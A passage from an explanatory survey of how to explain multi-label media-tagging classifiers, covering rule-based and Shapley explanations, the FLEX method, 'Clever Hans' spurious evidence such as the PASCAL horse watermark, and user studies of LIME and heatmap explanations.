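- A feature with no effect gets zero.
- If two predictions are added together, so are their explanations.

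It has been proved that any method with all four of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive must explain each output separately. Shapley Chains mixes tags, so it lacks at least one of these guarantees, though that doesn't make it wrong. For most tagging tools, the sensible default is to explain each tag separately using the whole model, and to show links between tags as extra information.

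### Rules for one tag, a group or the whole set

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an item, such as whether a song's tempo is above 120 beats per minute, and then votes for some tags. The forest assigns a tag if more than half the trees vote for it. *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (Mylonas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2022) turns these votes into a rule such as "if the tempo is between 118 and 140 and the song has no vocals, then the tags are 'energetic' and 'instrumental'".

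In one example, nine trees vote on five tags, and the forest predicts the second, fourth and fifth. Eight trees vote for the second tag, but five are enough for a majority, so the method picks five of the eight, preferring trees that test the same features, and combines their conditions. If one tree requires a tempo above 110 and another requires one above 118, the rule uses 118. As long as an item stays within the combined ranges, those five trees will vote the same way and the tag can't change, which LIME doesn't guarantee.

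The rule can cover one tag, the whole predicted set, or a group of tags that often occur together in the data. To cover the whole set, the method needs trees that voted for all three tags at once, and there are six. Sometimes too few trees do this. For example, if one tree votes for "war" and "drama", a second only for "war" and a third only for "drama", both tags win two votes out of three, but only one tree predicted both. The method then has to combine the conditions of all the trees, which makes the rule very narrow.

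Mylonas and colleagues tested the three versions on four small tables of data, none about media. These are the average numbers of conditions an operator would have to read per item in three of those tables.

| Data | One rule for the whole set | One rule per label, added up | Rules for frequent groups, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| River water quality (14 labels) | 16.4 | 57.6 | 153.3 |
| Colours of national flags (7 labels) | 18.2 | 62.6 | 111.7 |
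| Machine failures (4 labels) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A single rule for the whole set of tags is the shortest, but it poorly suits an editor who wants to keep four tags and reject one, because it doesn't show which condition belongs to which tag. Rules for groups of tags are repetitive because one tag can be in several groups. The tool can limit how many of these rules it shows, starting with those for the most common groups. Group rules would suit tags that an editor nearly always uses together, such as "zombies" and "horror".

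The guarantee makes the rules narrow. In one example, the whole-set rule for a machine with a torque of 65.3 required a torque between 65.2 and 65.5, although torque in the data ranged from 4.2 to 76.2. Across the four collections, whole-set rules applied to only 1% to 5% of items, so a person learns little from them about how the model treats other items. Rules from a competing method, MARLENA, needed only 2.5 to 6 conditions but were right for only 62% to 85% of the items they covered. MARLENA's rule for the same machine allowed an air temperature of up to 303 kelvins, yet raising the temperature from 300.7 to 302 removed two of the three predicted failures. Another method, CHIRPS, explained one of the failures with an empty rule.

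An operator could hardly read 16 conditions for every song, and Mylonas and colleagues left a user study for future work. The method also works only for random forests, while most of the film, image and music taggers described so far are neural networks.

*Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) uses rules as the classifier, so the explanation is the model itself. Some of its rules predict several labels at once, such as all the colours on a flag. But the classifier applies the rules in order, and a later rule can't overwrite an earlier one, so a person may have to read all the earlier rules to understand why a label is missing.

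Software can also create the groups. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Extreme Multi-label Learning*, Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had a network compress 708 ingredients from 3,379 BBC recipes into a few learned groups, then used LIME to show which part of a photo supported a group. One group for fried chicken was "garlic, onion, chicken stock, silverside, garlic bread", and one for a halloumi dish was "olive oil, dandelion, honeycomb, agar-agar, bone marrow". An operator can't confirm or reject groups like these, so the highlighted region isn't much help. The network also did badly on rare ingredients. It hardly ever predicted "T-bone steak", even though the collection included a recipe for chargrilled T-bone steak.

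### FLEX

White (2026) proposed FLEX (Fisher LDA Explainer) in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*. Unlike LIME, which explains a tag on one item, FLEX explains a tag across a whole collection. For each tag, it produces one list of features that count towards the tag and another of features that count against it. It needs only the items' features and the classifier's yes-or-no predictions.

For each tag $j$, FLEX calculates the average features $\mu_j^1$ of the items that the classifier gave the tag, and the average $\mu_j^0$ of the other items. The difference shows, for example, that "murder" is more common in the plots of crime films. But words that tend to occur together would then get credit for each other, so FLEX also measures how features vary together among items with the same tag. This is the pooled covariance,

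$$S_w=\frac{1}{\sum_j n_j}\sum_{j}\;\sum_{i\text{ with tag }j}(x_i-\mu_j^1)(x_i-\mu_j^1)^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features of item $i$ and $n_j$ is the number of items with tag $j$. "Pooled" means that all the tags share one covariance. An item with three tags counts three times, and one without tags doesn't count. The weights for tag $j$ are then

$$W_j=(S_w+\gamma I)^{-1}(\mu_j^1-\mu_j^0),$$

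where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. A feature goes on one of the lists only if its average differs significantly between items with and without the tag. It counts towards the tag if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative.

Suppose crime films score 0.6 higher than other films on "murder" and 0.3 higher on "detective", and that

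$$S_w+\gamma I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights are then 0.6 for "murder" and 0 for "detective", because films with "detective" in the plot tend to mention "murder" too, and this accounts for the whole difference for "detective". If that difference were only 0.1, the weight for "detective" would be about −0.27, and the word would be listed as evidence against "crime" even though it is more common in crime films. An operator who thought the list showed words that rarely appear in crime films would be misled.

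White tested FLEX on five standard collections and six classifiers. Three classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees) treated each label separately. The others were a set of ten classifier chains, a method that copies labels from similar items, and one that predicts small groups of labels together. The main measure was AUC, the chance that FLEX gives a higher score to a case where the classifier assigned a label than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and FLEX scored at least 0.90 for every combination of collection and classifier.

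To test whether pooling helps, White compared FLEX with a version that calculates a separate covariance for each label. These are the results for the random forest. Precision is the share of the explanation's labels that the classifier had also assigned.

| Collection | Labels | AUC, pooled | AUC, separate | Precision, pooled | Precision, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast (genes) | 14 | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
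| Emotions (music) | 6 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Scene (images) | 6 | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Genbase (genomics) | 27 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Enron (emails) | 53 | 0.994 | 0.814 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

Pooling the covariance estimate across labels raised AUC most on the Enron emails, by 0.180. Each Enron label has an average of 64 positive examples and there are 1,001 features, so a separate covariance for each label would require estimating about 500,000 numbers from about 64 emails, whereas pooling uses the emails from all the labels. On the Genbase data, pooling made results worse because each label has its own distinctive feature, which the shared estimate obscures.

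Part of the Enron gain may come from White's choice of $\gamma$, the median feature variance with a minimum of one millionth. If more than half of the 1,001 words never occur in a label's 64 emails, the median variance is zero and $\gamma$ drops to the minimum, which leaves the separate version with almost nothing to stabilise it. A larger $\gamma$ might have narrowed the gap without any pooling.

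White also scored FLEX on the same predictions it was fitted to. A high AUC therefore shows that FLEX can summarise those predictions, but it may do worse on new films. The comparison with separate covariances is fair in this respect, because both versions had the same advantage. The comparison with explanations based on decision trees and the lasso is less fair, because White fitted those to one half of the data and scored them on the other. White acknowledges this difference.

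Even with this advantage, FLEX did no better than the other methods overall when each explanation could use five features or fewer. It matched or beat them with about 20 or more, except on Genbase, but an operator is less likely to read an explanation that long.

The results are weakest for rare labels. For one rare Yeast label, FLEX's precision was 0.114, which means that in about eight of every nine cases where FLEX assigned the label, the classifier had not. White also left out labels that a classifier had predicted fewer than five times. The same cutoff could exclude much of the tag list in a media catalogue.

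### Do small weights reveal wrong reasons?

White argues that a tag with small weights may be a "right label" predicted for the wrong reason. A theorem in the paper links the overall size of a tag's weights to how well the tag's two groups separate:

$$\frac{d_j}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}\;\le\;\lVert W_j\rVert\;\le\;\frac{d_j}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between the two group averages, adjusted for how much the features vary, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S_w+\gamma I$. The limits are fairly loose, since two tags with equal separation could have weights that differ in size by a factor of up to 3.5 on the music data and up to about 19 on the Enron data.

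The theorem concerns only how well the groups separate, not whether the evidence is legitimate. If all the horse photos in a collection carry the same watermark and no other photos do, the watermark separates them perfectly, so it would get a large weight and "horse" would pass the check. Conversely, "suspenseful" might properly depend on many faint clues, and the check would then wrongly flag it because the weights are small.

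Later in the paper, White switches to a second warning sign, concentration, which is the largest weight divided by the average weight. The idea is that different classifiers will rely on the same feature if it dominates, but will each use their own mixture of features if none does. On the music data, the top feature for "quiet-still" had 4.7 times the average weight, and the classifiers' own explanations partly agreed with FLEX. For "happy-pleased" the ratio was 3.4, and the classifiers differed both in their explanations and in which songs they tagged. The random forest assigned the tag 26 times, and the method that copies from similar items assigned it 58 times.

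In all five collections, labels with higher concentration tended to have less disagreement about reasons. The correlation was −0.57 for Enron, where the test covered 32 of the 53 labels, and −0.55 for Genbase. It was not statistically significant for the other three collections, two of which had only six labels each.

This check would also miss the watermark, since every classifier would rely on it. White compared classifiers with each other and never tested FLEX on a classifier known to rely on a wrong reason. Concentration may still help find tags whose suggestions would change if the company switched models, which is a reason to review those tags more often.

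The signed lists are more promising than the size of the weights. If "Venice" were at the top of the positive list for "serial killer", an editor would see that something was wrong. This check works only when features have readable names, as words do, and many sound features lack them. The top feature for "quiet-still" measures how much the second mel-frequency cepstral coefficient, a number describing the tone of a sound, varies between segments. Few cataloguers could judge whether that is a good reason to apply the tag. Because the lists are the same for every item, they suit an editor reviewing a tag's definition better than an operator deciding about one film.

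### When deleting a word changes the cluster

Systems that divide the tags among several models may have a further problem. In Minici and colleagues' film-tagging system, a film can receive tags only from its own cluster. The problem is inferred from that design, and no one has measured it.

When LIME deletes words from a plot, the numbers that represent the plot change, so some of the altered copies may be nearest to a different cluster. If that cluster's network doesn't have the tag, it produces no score for it, and a tool would probably enter zero.

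Suppose the system gives a comedy about a gang of bank robbers a score of 0.70 for "bank robbery". Deleting "gang" from the plot would lower the score to 0.60 if the film stayed in its cluster. But the deletion moves the film to a cluster of romantic comedies that lacks the tag, so the tool records a fall of 0.70 instead of 0.10. The operator would see "gang" as strong evidence for a bank robbery, although its main effect was to determine which network processed the plot.

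The explanation is still faithful in one sense, because deleting "gang" would make the suggestion disappear. But it combines two different reasons in one number. The sudden drop to zero is also hard for a linear model to fit, so the weights of the other words become less reliable.

A tool can avoid this by keeping every altered copy in the original film's cluster and explaining only the score from that cluster's network. It can explain the choice of cluster separately, for example by showing which words brought the plot closer to the heist films than to the romantic comedies. That second explanation could also help an operator spot missing tags. If the operator sees that the system has put a heist film among the romantic comedies, "bank robbery" is an obvious tag to add by hand.

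## How can a correct tag rest on the wrong evidence?

A classifier can correctly tag a photo "horse" because of something in the photo other than the horse. Such evidence is spurious if it occurs with the tag in the training data but has no real connection with the tag's meaning. Researchers call models that rely on spurious evidence "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans gave the right answer about 90% of the time by watching the questioner's reactions, as Samek and Müller (2019) recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers needed controlled experiments to discover this, because they couldn't tell from the number of correct answers how Hans reached them.

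### The horse watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photos that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It uses 20 tags, and a photo can have several. Nearly a third of the boat photos, for example, also show a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on these photos. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older kind of model. It describes small patches of a photo by their edges and textures, summarises the patches in each of eight overlapping areas, such as the bottom left quarter, and adds up the evidence for each tag. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photos in 1,000 classes.

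The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some photos the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps highlighted a watermark in the corner that credited the source. About a fifth of the horse photos had this watermark, and those photos all came from the same horse-themed website.

When the researchers cut the watermark out of one photo, the Fisher-vector model dropped the "horse" tag, although the horse was still clearly visible. The model correctly withheld the tag from a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but assigned it after the researchers pasted the watermark into the corner. The meadow may have helped, since horses often stand on grass, but it wasn't enough without the watermark.

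The "boat" tag had a similar problem to "horse". The same model recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the photo, and the boats themselves often counted against the tag because they hid some of the water. When the researchers gave it a photo of a shipwreck on land, it suggested "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network avoided these mistakes because it had already learned from ImageNet what many animals and objects look like. The Fisher-vector model was trained only on the small PASCAL collection. It also summarised each area of the photo separately, which made it easy to learn to associate a pattern in the bottom left corner with horses.

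### Why the test score looked fine

The researchers scored each tag by average precision, which is based on ranking all the test photos by the model's score for that tag. It is 100% if every photo that deserves the tag ranks above every photo that doesn't. For "horse", the Fisher-vector model got 80.5% and the network got 81.6%, which is not a significant difference. "Horse" was among the Fisher-vector model's four best tags.

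The training and test photos came from the same collection, and about a fifth of the horse photos in each had the watermark, so a model that relied on the watermark scored better on the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 horse photos. The model finds 20 by their watermark, 30 by the hurdles in showjumping scenes, and 30 of the remaining 50 by the horse itself. That is 80% of the horses, and a bigger test set from the same source would give the same result. In a catalogue of horses in fields, with no watermarks or hurdles, the model would find only 60%.

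Comparing the two models' scores tag by tag wouldn't have helped either. The Fisher-vector model scored far below the network on "bird" (46% against 81%) and "dog" (42% against 76%), so anyone looking for a faulty tag would have started with those tags.

Splitting the test photos by whether they had the watermark would have exposed the problem. The Fisher-vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in photos with the watermark than in photos without it, while the network found about the same share in both. But someone has to suspect the watermark before making that comparison, and nobody did for almost a decade. An operator reviewing the Fisher-vector model's suggestions would have repeatedly, and correctly, confirmed "horse".

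### SpRAy: sorting the heatmaps into groups

One suspicious heatmap is easy to notice, but nobody can look through the heatmaps for every tag on every photo. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. It computes a heatmap for the same tag on every photo in question.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
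3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most, and uses the links to form groups.
4. It estimates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person looks at examples from each.

The last step uses some linear algebra. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the number of links each heatmap has. SpRAy calculates the eigenvalues of

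$$L=D-W.$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose three heatmaps highlight a corner and three highlight a horse, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one link also joins the two trios, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, so that they could compare tags with different numbers of photos.)

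For the Fisher-vector model's "horse" tag, SpRAy found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the watermark in upright photos
- detecting hurdles and other signs of showjumping
- detecting the watermark in wide photos

The watermark probably appears twice because shrinking upright and wide photos to the same square distorts them differently. The network's heatmaps for "horse" formed a single group. Grouping the photos themselves didn't reveal the watermark, because the groups reflected composition and colour.

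SpRAy can also rank tags by how clearly their heatmaps separate into groups. "Horse" came first among the Fisher-vector model's 20 tags and "boat" second. An editor with thousands of tags to check could use such a ranking to decide which to inspect first. The ranking would miss some faults, though. If every horse photo had the watermark in the same corner, the heatmaps might all look alike and form one group. SpRAy also has very little to sort when a rare tag has only ten photos.

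The network had a fault of its own, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 tags by hand. It accepted only square images, so the software filled the space above and below a wide photo with copies of its edge pixels. For a photo of a plane in flight, this produced smooth blue strips. SpRAy found a small group of "aeroplane" heatmaps that highlighted these strips.

To check, the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane" the most, and plain sky blue lowered it the least. On photos without aeroplanes, adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aircraft, with the filled space as a misleading extra cue.

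Another of their measures would not have caught it. PASCAL photos come with boxes drawn around the objects, so the researchers could calculate

$$\mu=\frac{\text{average relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average relevance per pixel inside the box}},$$

counting only positive relevance. A high value means that the model relies on the surroundings. The network's value for "aeroplane" was low, because in most photos the aircraft itself had far more relevance per pixel than the background.

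An operator would be unlikely to catch the fault either, because the strips aren't in the original photo. A tagging tool that lays the heatmap over the original may cut off the only part of the heatmap that would have looked wrong.

### Music tags that depend on tempo or inaudible sound

*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) uses "horse" for any music system that appears to solve a problem but doesn't. One example was a neural network that sorted short recordings into seven dance styles and got 190 of 206 right. The recordings came from a collection that its creators had intended for learning the rhythmic patterns of each dance.

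Sturm sped up or slowed down the recordings without changing their pitch. Changes of at most 6% reduced the system's accuracy to the level of guessing, while raising or lowering the pitch by up to 16% had little effect. For a dozen cha-cha recordings, an average increase of 3.7 beats per minute changed the answer, usually to "tango". The system also assigned dance styles with high confidence to evenly spaced bursts of noise, depending on their speed. Stressing every third burst, as in a waltz, didn't make it favour "waltz".

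Tempo is a fair clue to the style of dance music, but the system relied on it far too heavily. Competition rules require 120 to 128 beats per minute for a cha-cha and 124 to 132 for a tango. Those ranges overlap, and a cha-cha played 3% faster is still a cha-cha.

In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) found systems that relied on sounds people can't hear. They tested six genre classifiers on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 30-second excerpts in ten genres. When they filtered out frequencies below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing, they heard no difference, but all six classifiers became much less accurate.

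Sturm (2013) catalogues other problems with GTZAN in *The GTZAN dataset*. Its 100 blues excerpts come from only nine artists, and Bob Marley accounts for more than a third of the reggae. A random split puts the same artists in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well by recognising an artist's sound. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues therefore also tried a split that kept artists apart and left out 70 repeated or distorted excerpts. These are the accuracies of one of the six classifiers; guessing would give 10%.

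| Test recordings | Random split | Artists kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 55.0% |
| Without sound below 20 Hz | 31.6% | 22.4% |

The drops in performance after filtering may exaggerate how much information the inaudible sound contained, because the classifiers were not trained on filtered recordings and some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar input. But the inaudible sound did contain some information, since a simple decision tree that used only the sound below 20 Hz got 60.4% right with the random split. The tree got only 22.5% right when the training and test sets shared no artists, so the inaudible sound probably helped mostly by identifying the artist or the recording rather than the genre.

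An operator could listen to the excerpt all day without finding this evidence. An explanation made of instruments, like audioLIME's, wouldn't isolate it either.

### Tags that usually appear together

The wrong evidence for a tag can also be something that another tag names. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied this in COCO-Stuff, a version of the COCO photo collection with 171 labels. In its training set, 2,209 photos show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one. A model can do well on such data by treating the skier as part of the skis.

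They measure how much a tag $b$ depends on another tag $z$ with the ratio

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average score for } b \text{ on photos with both } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average score for } b \text{ on photos with } b \text{ but not } z}.$$

If ski photos with people score 0.8 for "ski" on average and ski photos without people score 0.2, the ratio is 4. Cataloguers can calculate this ratio from their confirmed tags and the model's scores, without computing heatmaps. A high ratio is a reason to check whether the model relies on the people, but it isn't proof that it does. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without a rider appear from more varied angles, so the skateboards in those photos may be harder to recognise.

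For the 20 most biased labels, average precision was 66.2% when the labelled item appeared with what usually appears alongside it and 24.5% when it didn't. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment from scratch for *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* and got 65.0% and 23.9%.

Part of that gap comes from the difference in group size. The test photos include 984 that show skis with a person but only nine that show skis alone, and each group is mixed with the same 39,511 photos without skis. If a model found all the skis in both groups and wrongly tagged 100 of the photos without skis, its precision would be 984/1,084, or 91%, for the large group and 9/109, or 8%, for the small one, even though it recognised skis equally well in both. The bias ratio avoids this problem because it uses only photos that contain skis.

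Singh and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake that can result. A model may miss a microwave that stands outdoors, or it may suggest "refrigerator" for a kitchen that has only a microwave. An operator can quickly reject the "refrigerator" tag, but can't confirm "microwave" for the outdoor image because the model didn't suggest it.

### Do newer models still do this?

Models trained on far more data than PASCAL contains still rely on spurious evidence. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) had reviewers examine 5,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet class and a visual feature that a network used to recognise it. The reviewers judged 630 of these features spurious, affecting 357 of the 1,000 classes. All 89 models the researchers then tested were less accurate on photos where the spurious features were weak or absent.

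The gap was largest for CLIP models, which learn to match images with text and are part of many vision-language systems. Different models also tended to have the same biases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a tag rests on sound reasons.

*SpurLens* (March 2025) tested models that answer questions about images in words. In one example, a bird feeder led the model LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there. When strong spurious cues were present, models reported absent objects at least five times as often across the COCO categories and at least 18 times as often for ImageNet. These ratios don't show how common the errors are, since a fivefold increase could be from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%. The strongest models of late 2026 may also do better than those tested.

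Wrong suggestions are easier to deal with than correct ones based on the wrong evidence. If a model suggests "bird" because it detects a bird feeder, an operator can see that the feeder is empty and reject the tag. If a bird is sitting on the feeder, the model may suggest "bird" for the same bad reason, and the operator will rightly accept it.

### When is context fair evidence?

The same feature can be spurious for one tag and essential to another. Wang and colleagues point out that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore", and that flowers are real evidence for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Even the horse watermark would be good evidence for a tag such as "stock photo". A single list of forbidden evidence therefore can't work for every tag in a catalogue.

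Context can also help with tags that name objects. A blurred shape on the horizon is more likely to be a boat if there is water beneath it. Singh and colleagues trained a model to separate its heatmaps for an object and its usual companion. Average precision rose from 24.5% to 26.4% on images of the object without its companion, but fell from 66.2% to 64.9% on images with both. They suggest that the model had been getting useful information from the surroundings. When a boat is in plain view, though, the model should base the tag on the boat itself, because boats also sit on trailers and most stretches of water have no boats.

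The tag "winter" is harder to judge because it doesn't name an object in the photo. Snow may be the best evidence of winter in an undated photo of a street, although a well-known experiment shows that it is poor evidence for telling a wolf from a husky. Snow isn't conclusive, since glaciers have it in July and many places have winters without it. But it is fair evidence because cold weather produces snow, and will do so in next year's photos too, whereas the watermark went with horses only because of where one set of photos came from.

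Whether snow is good evidence for "winter" also depends on how the catalogue defines the tag. If it means a photo that looks wintry, snow is part of what the tag describes. If it means a photo taken between December and February, snow is only a clue, and the date in the file is a better one.

Music often helps make a film suspenseful, and composers write it partly for that purpose. A model that uses tense music to suggest "suspenseful" is therefore using some of the same evidence as the audience. But if it responds to any low strings, it will also suggest the tag for a calm whale documentary with a cello soundtrack. If it responds to the sound of one studio's recordings, it is relying on a cue that has nothing to do with suspense, like a watermark in an image.

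### The removal test

An operator who doubts a piece of evidence can ask two questions about removing it. Would the tag still be true? And would the model still suggest it? The operator can usually answer the first by thinking about what the tag means, while the tool answers the second by editing the item and running the model again. For a horse photo with a watermark, the possible results are:

| What the tool removes | Is "horse" still true? | Does the model still suggest it? | What this indicates |
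|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Yes | No | The suggestion depended on the wrong evidence |
| Watermark | Yes | Yes | The model didn't need the watermark here |
| Horse | No | No | The suggestion depended on the horse |
| Horse | No | Yes | Some other evidence is enough for the model |

The tool should also show the scores, because the model may still suggest a tag but with a much lower score, as it could with "serial killer" when "Venice" is removed. Removing the watermark may change nothing if the photo also shows hurdles. Adding the evidence to an item where the tag is false, as with the sports car, avoids this problem. If the model then suggests "horse", the watermark can produce the tag without a horse.

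If someone took a photo in January, "winter" is still true after the tool erases the snow, so a strict test of whether the tag is still true would wrongly reject the snow as evidence. For tags like this, the operator should ask whether anything left in the photo would justify the tag. For "suspenseful", replacing the music is more informative than removing it. The model should still suggest the tag with a different piece of tense music, but it might reasonably drop the tag with a cheerful tune.

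A few tests can easily miss evidence that affects only some items. The watermark was on about a fifth of the horse photos, so an operator who examined five of them at random would have had a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of not seeing it. Examining 14 photos would have brought that chance below 5%.

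## Can people spot wrong evidence from an explanation?

An operator can remove a watermark to see whether the tag disappears, but will only think to do so if they already suspect the watermark. An explanation could prompt that suspicion if it highlights the corner containing the watermark and the operator realises that the model is relying on it. Researchers have tested students, crowd workers and doctors on similar tasks, but apparently not professional media taggers.

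### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photos, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten photos of wolves and huskies with a classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students wrote whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

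| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is unlikely to be luck. Only two students didn't mention snow at the end, so at most two had stopped mentioning it, while at least 13 had started. If students were equally likely to change in either direction, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in 400 times.

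But the experiment had no control group. Some students might have thought of snow just from looking at the photos again, or because being asked twice made them doubt their first answer. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, and the explanations might have lowered their trust in one of those too. The flaw was simple, and 12 students had spotted it without help.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with separate groups, using 242 crowd workers and a similar classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photos. Some groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. The classifier was wrong about half the photos, so recognising a husky did not help participants predict its answers.

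By the third test, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly. Those who had seen dummy heatmaps, which highlighted eye-catching parts of the photo regardless of the classifier, predicted 61.4% correctly. The figure was 84.1% with Grad-CAM, the best real method, and about 78% with Occlusion and SmoothGrad. Over the whole experiment, these three methods were significantly better than no heatmap. Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME, but their result makes it much less likely that the students had improved only because they looked twice.

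The same heatmap methods did not help with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. A heatmap for the tag "sad" might highlight a face without showing whether the model responded to the expression or the make-up.

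Words are easier to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. A version trained on cleaned posts scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the websites.

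Crowd workers who compared explanations from both versions were good at picking the version that would work better on new material. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen without them. The workers could also compare the faulty model with a more sensible one, which an operator reviewing suggestions wouldn't be able to do.

### Forecasting the model is not the same as judging a tag

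In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested a multi-label classifier for the 20 PASCAL tags, which is closer to a media tagger. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos.

For each photo, participants could study 12 similar examples. The network had found the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photo they had to make a forecast about. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct forecast.

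People who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't ($p=0.045$). The difference is less than one photo out of 14, and the heatmaps didn't make people more confident.

Participants also overestimated how often the network would be right. They predicted 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photos (42.9%). Their predictions were correct 79.4% of the time when the network found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

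The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, and these figures fit the overall score of the group with heatmaps. If they do describe that group, heatmaps mainly helped people forecast misses (about 30% correct without heatmaps and 44% with them), which an operator reviewing suggestions never sees. (Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm comparisons between kinds of photo, because they hadn't fully balanced the order of the tasks and included no photos in which the network correctly reported nothing.)

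The heatmaps also affected what people noticed. Participants were asked what the network was sensitive to. Things a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9% of the answers from people with heatmaps, compared with 54.6% from people without them. For horses, people with heatmaps mentioned colour and background less often. Heatmaps might therefore distract an operator from evidence spread over the whole photo, like the sepia tint of a "retro" picture.

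Forecasting requires a person to predict what the model will suggest, whether or not it is correct. An operator already knows the suggestion and has to decide whether it is correct. In one of Alqaraawi and colleagues' examples, the heatmap for "train" highlighted the rails. Someone who concluded that the network relies on rails might correctly forecast "train" for a photo of an empty track. An operator could reject that tag just by seeing that there was no train. Better forecasts are therefore evidence that people understand what the model relies on, but not that they would save fewer wrong tags.

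*How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that they helped more often in tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or finding its biases, than in tasks about the image. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the model only when its prediction was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the prediction was right.

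### Planting a flaw that nobody expects

The researchers in the husky experiment chose a flaw that was easy to guess. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied what happens when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In one task, the initials appeared only on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

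To check whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of those images switched to the class linked with the signal, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the signal and class. Below, "faulty" means spurious and "sound" means normal.

Let $E_F(x)$ and $E_S(x)$ be the faulty and sound models' heatmaps for an image $x$. Let $x^+$ be the same image with the signal added, $G$ an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal, and $S$ a measure of how alike two heatmaps look. The three measures are

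$$\text{known signal}=S\bigl(E_F(x^+),\,G\bigr),$$

$$\text{cause for concern}=S\bigl(E_F(x),\,E_S(x)\bigr),$$

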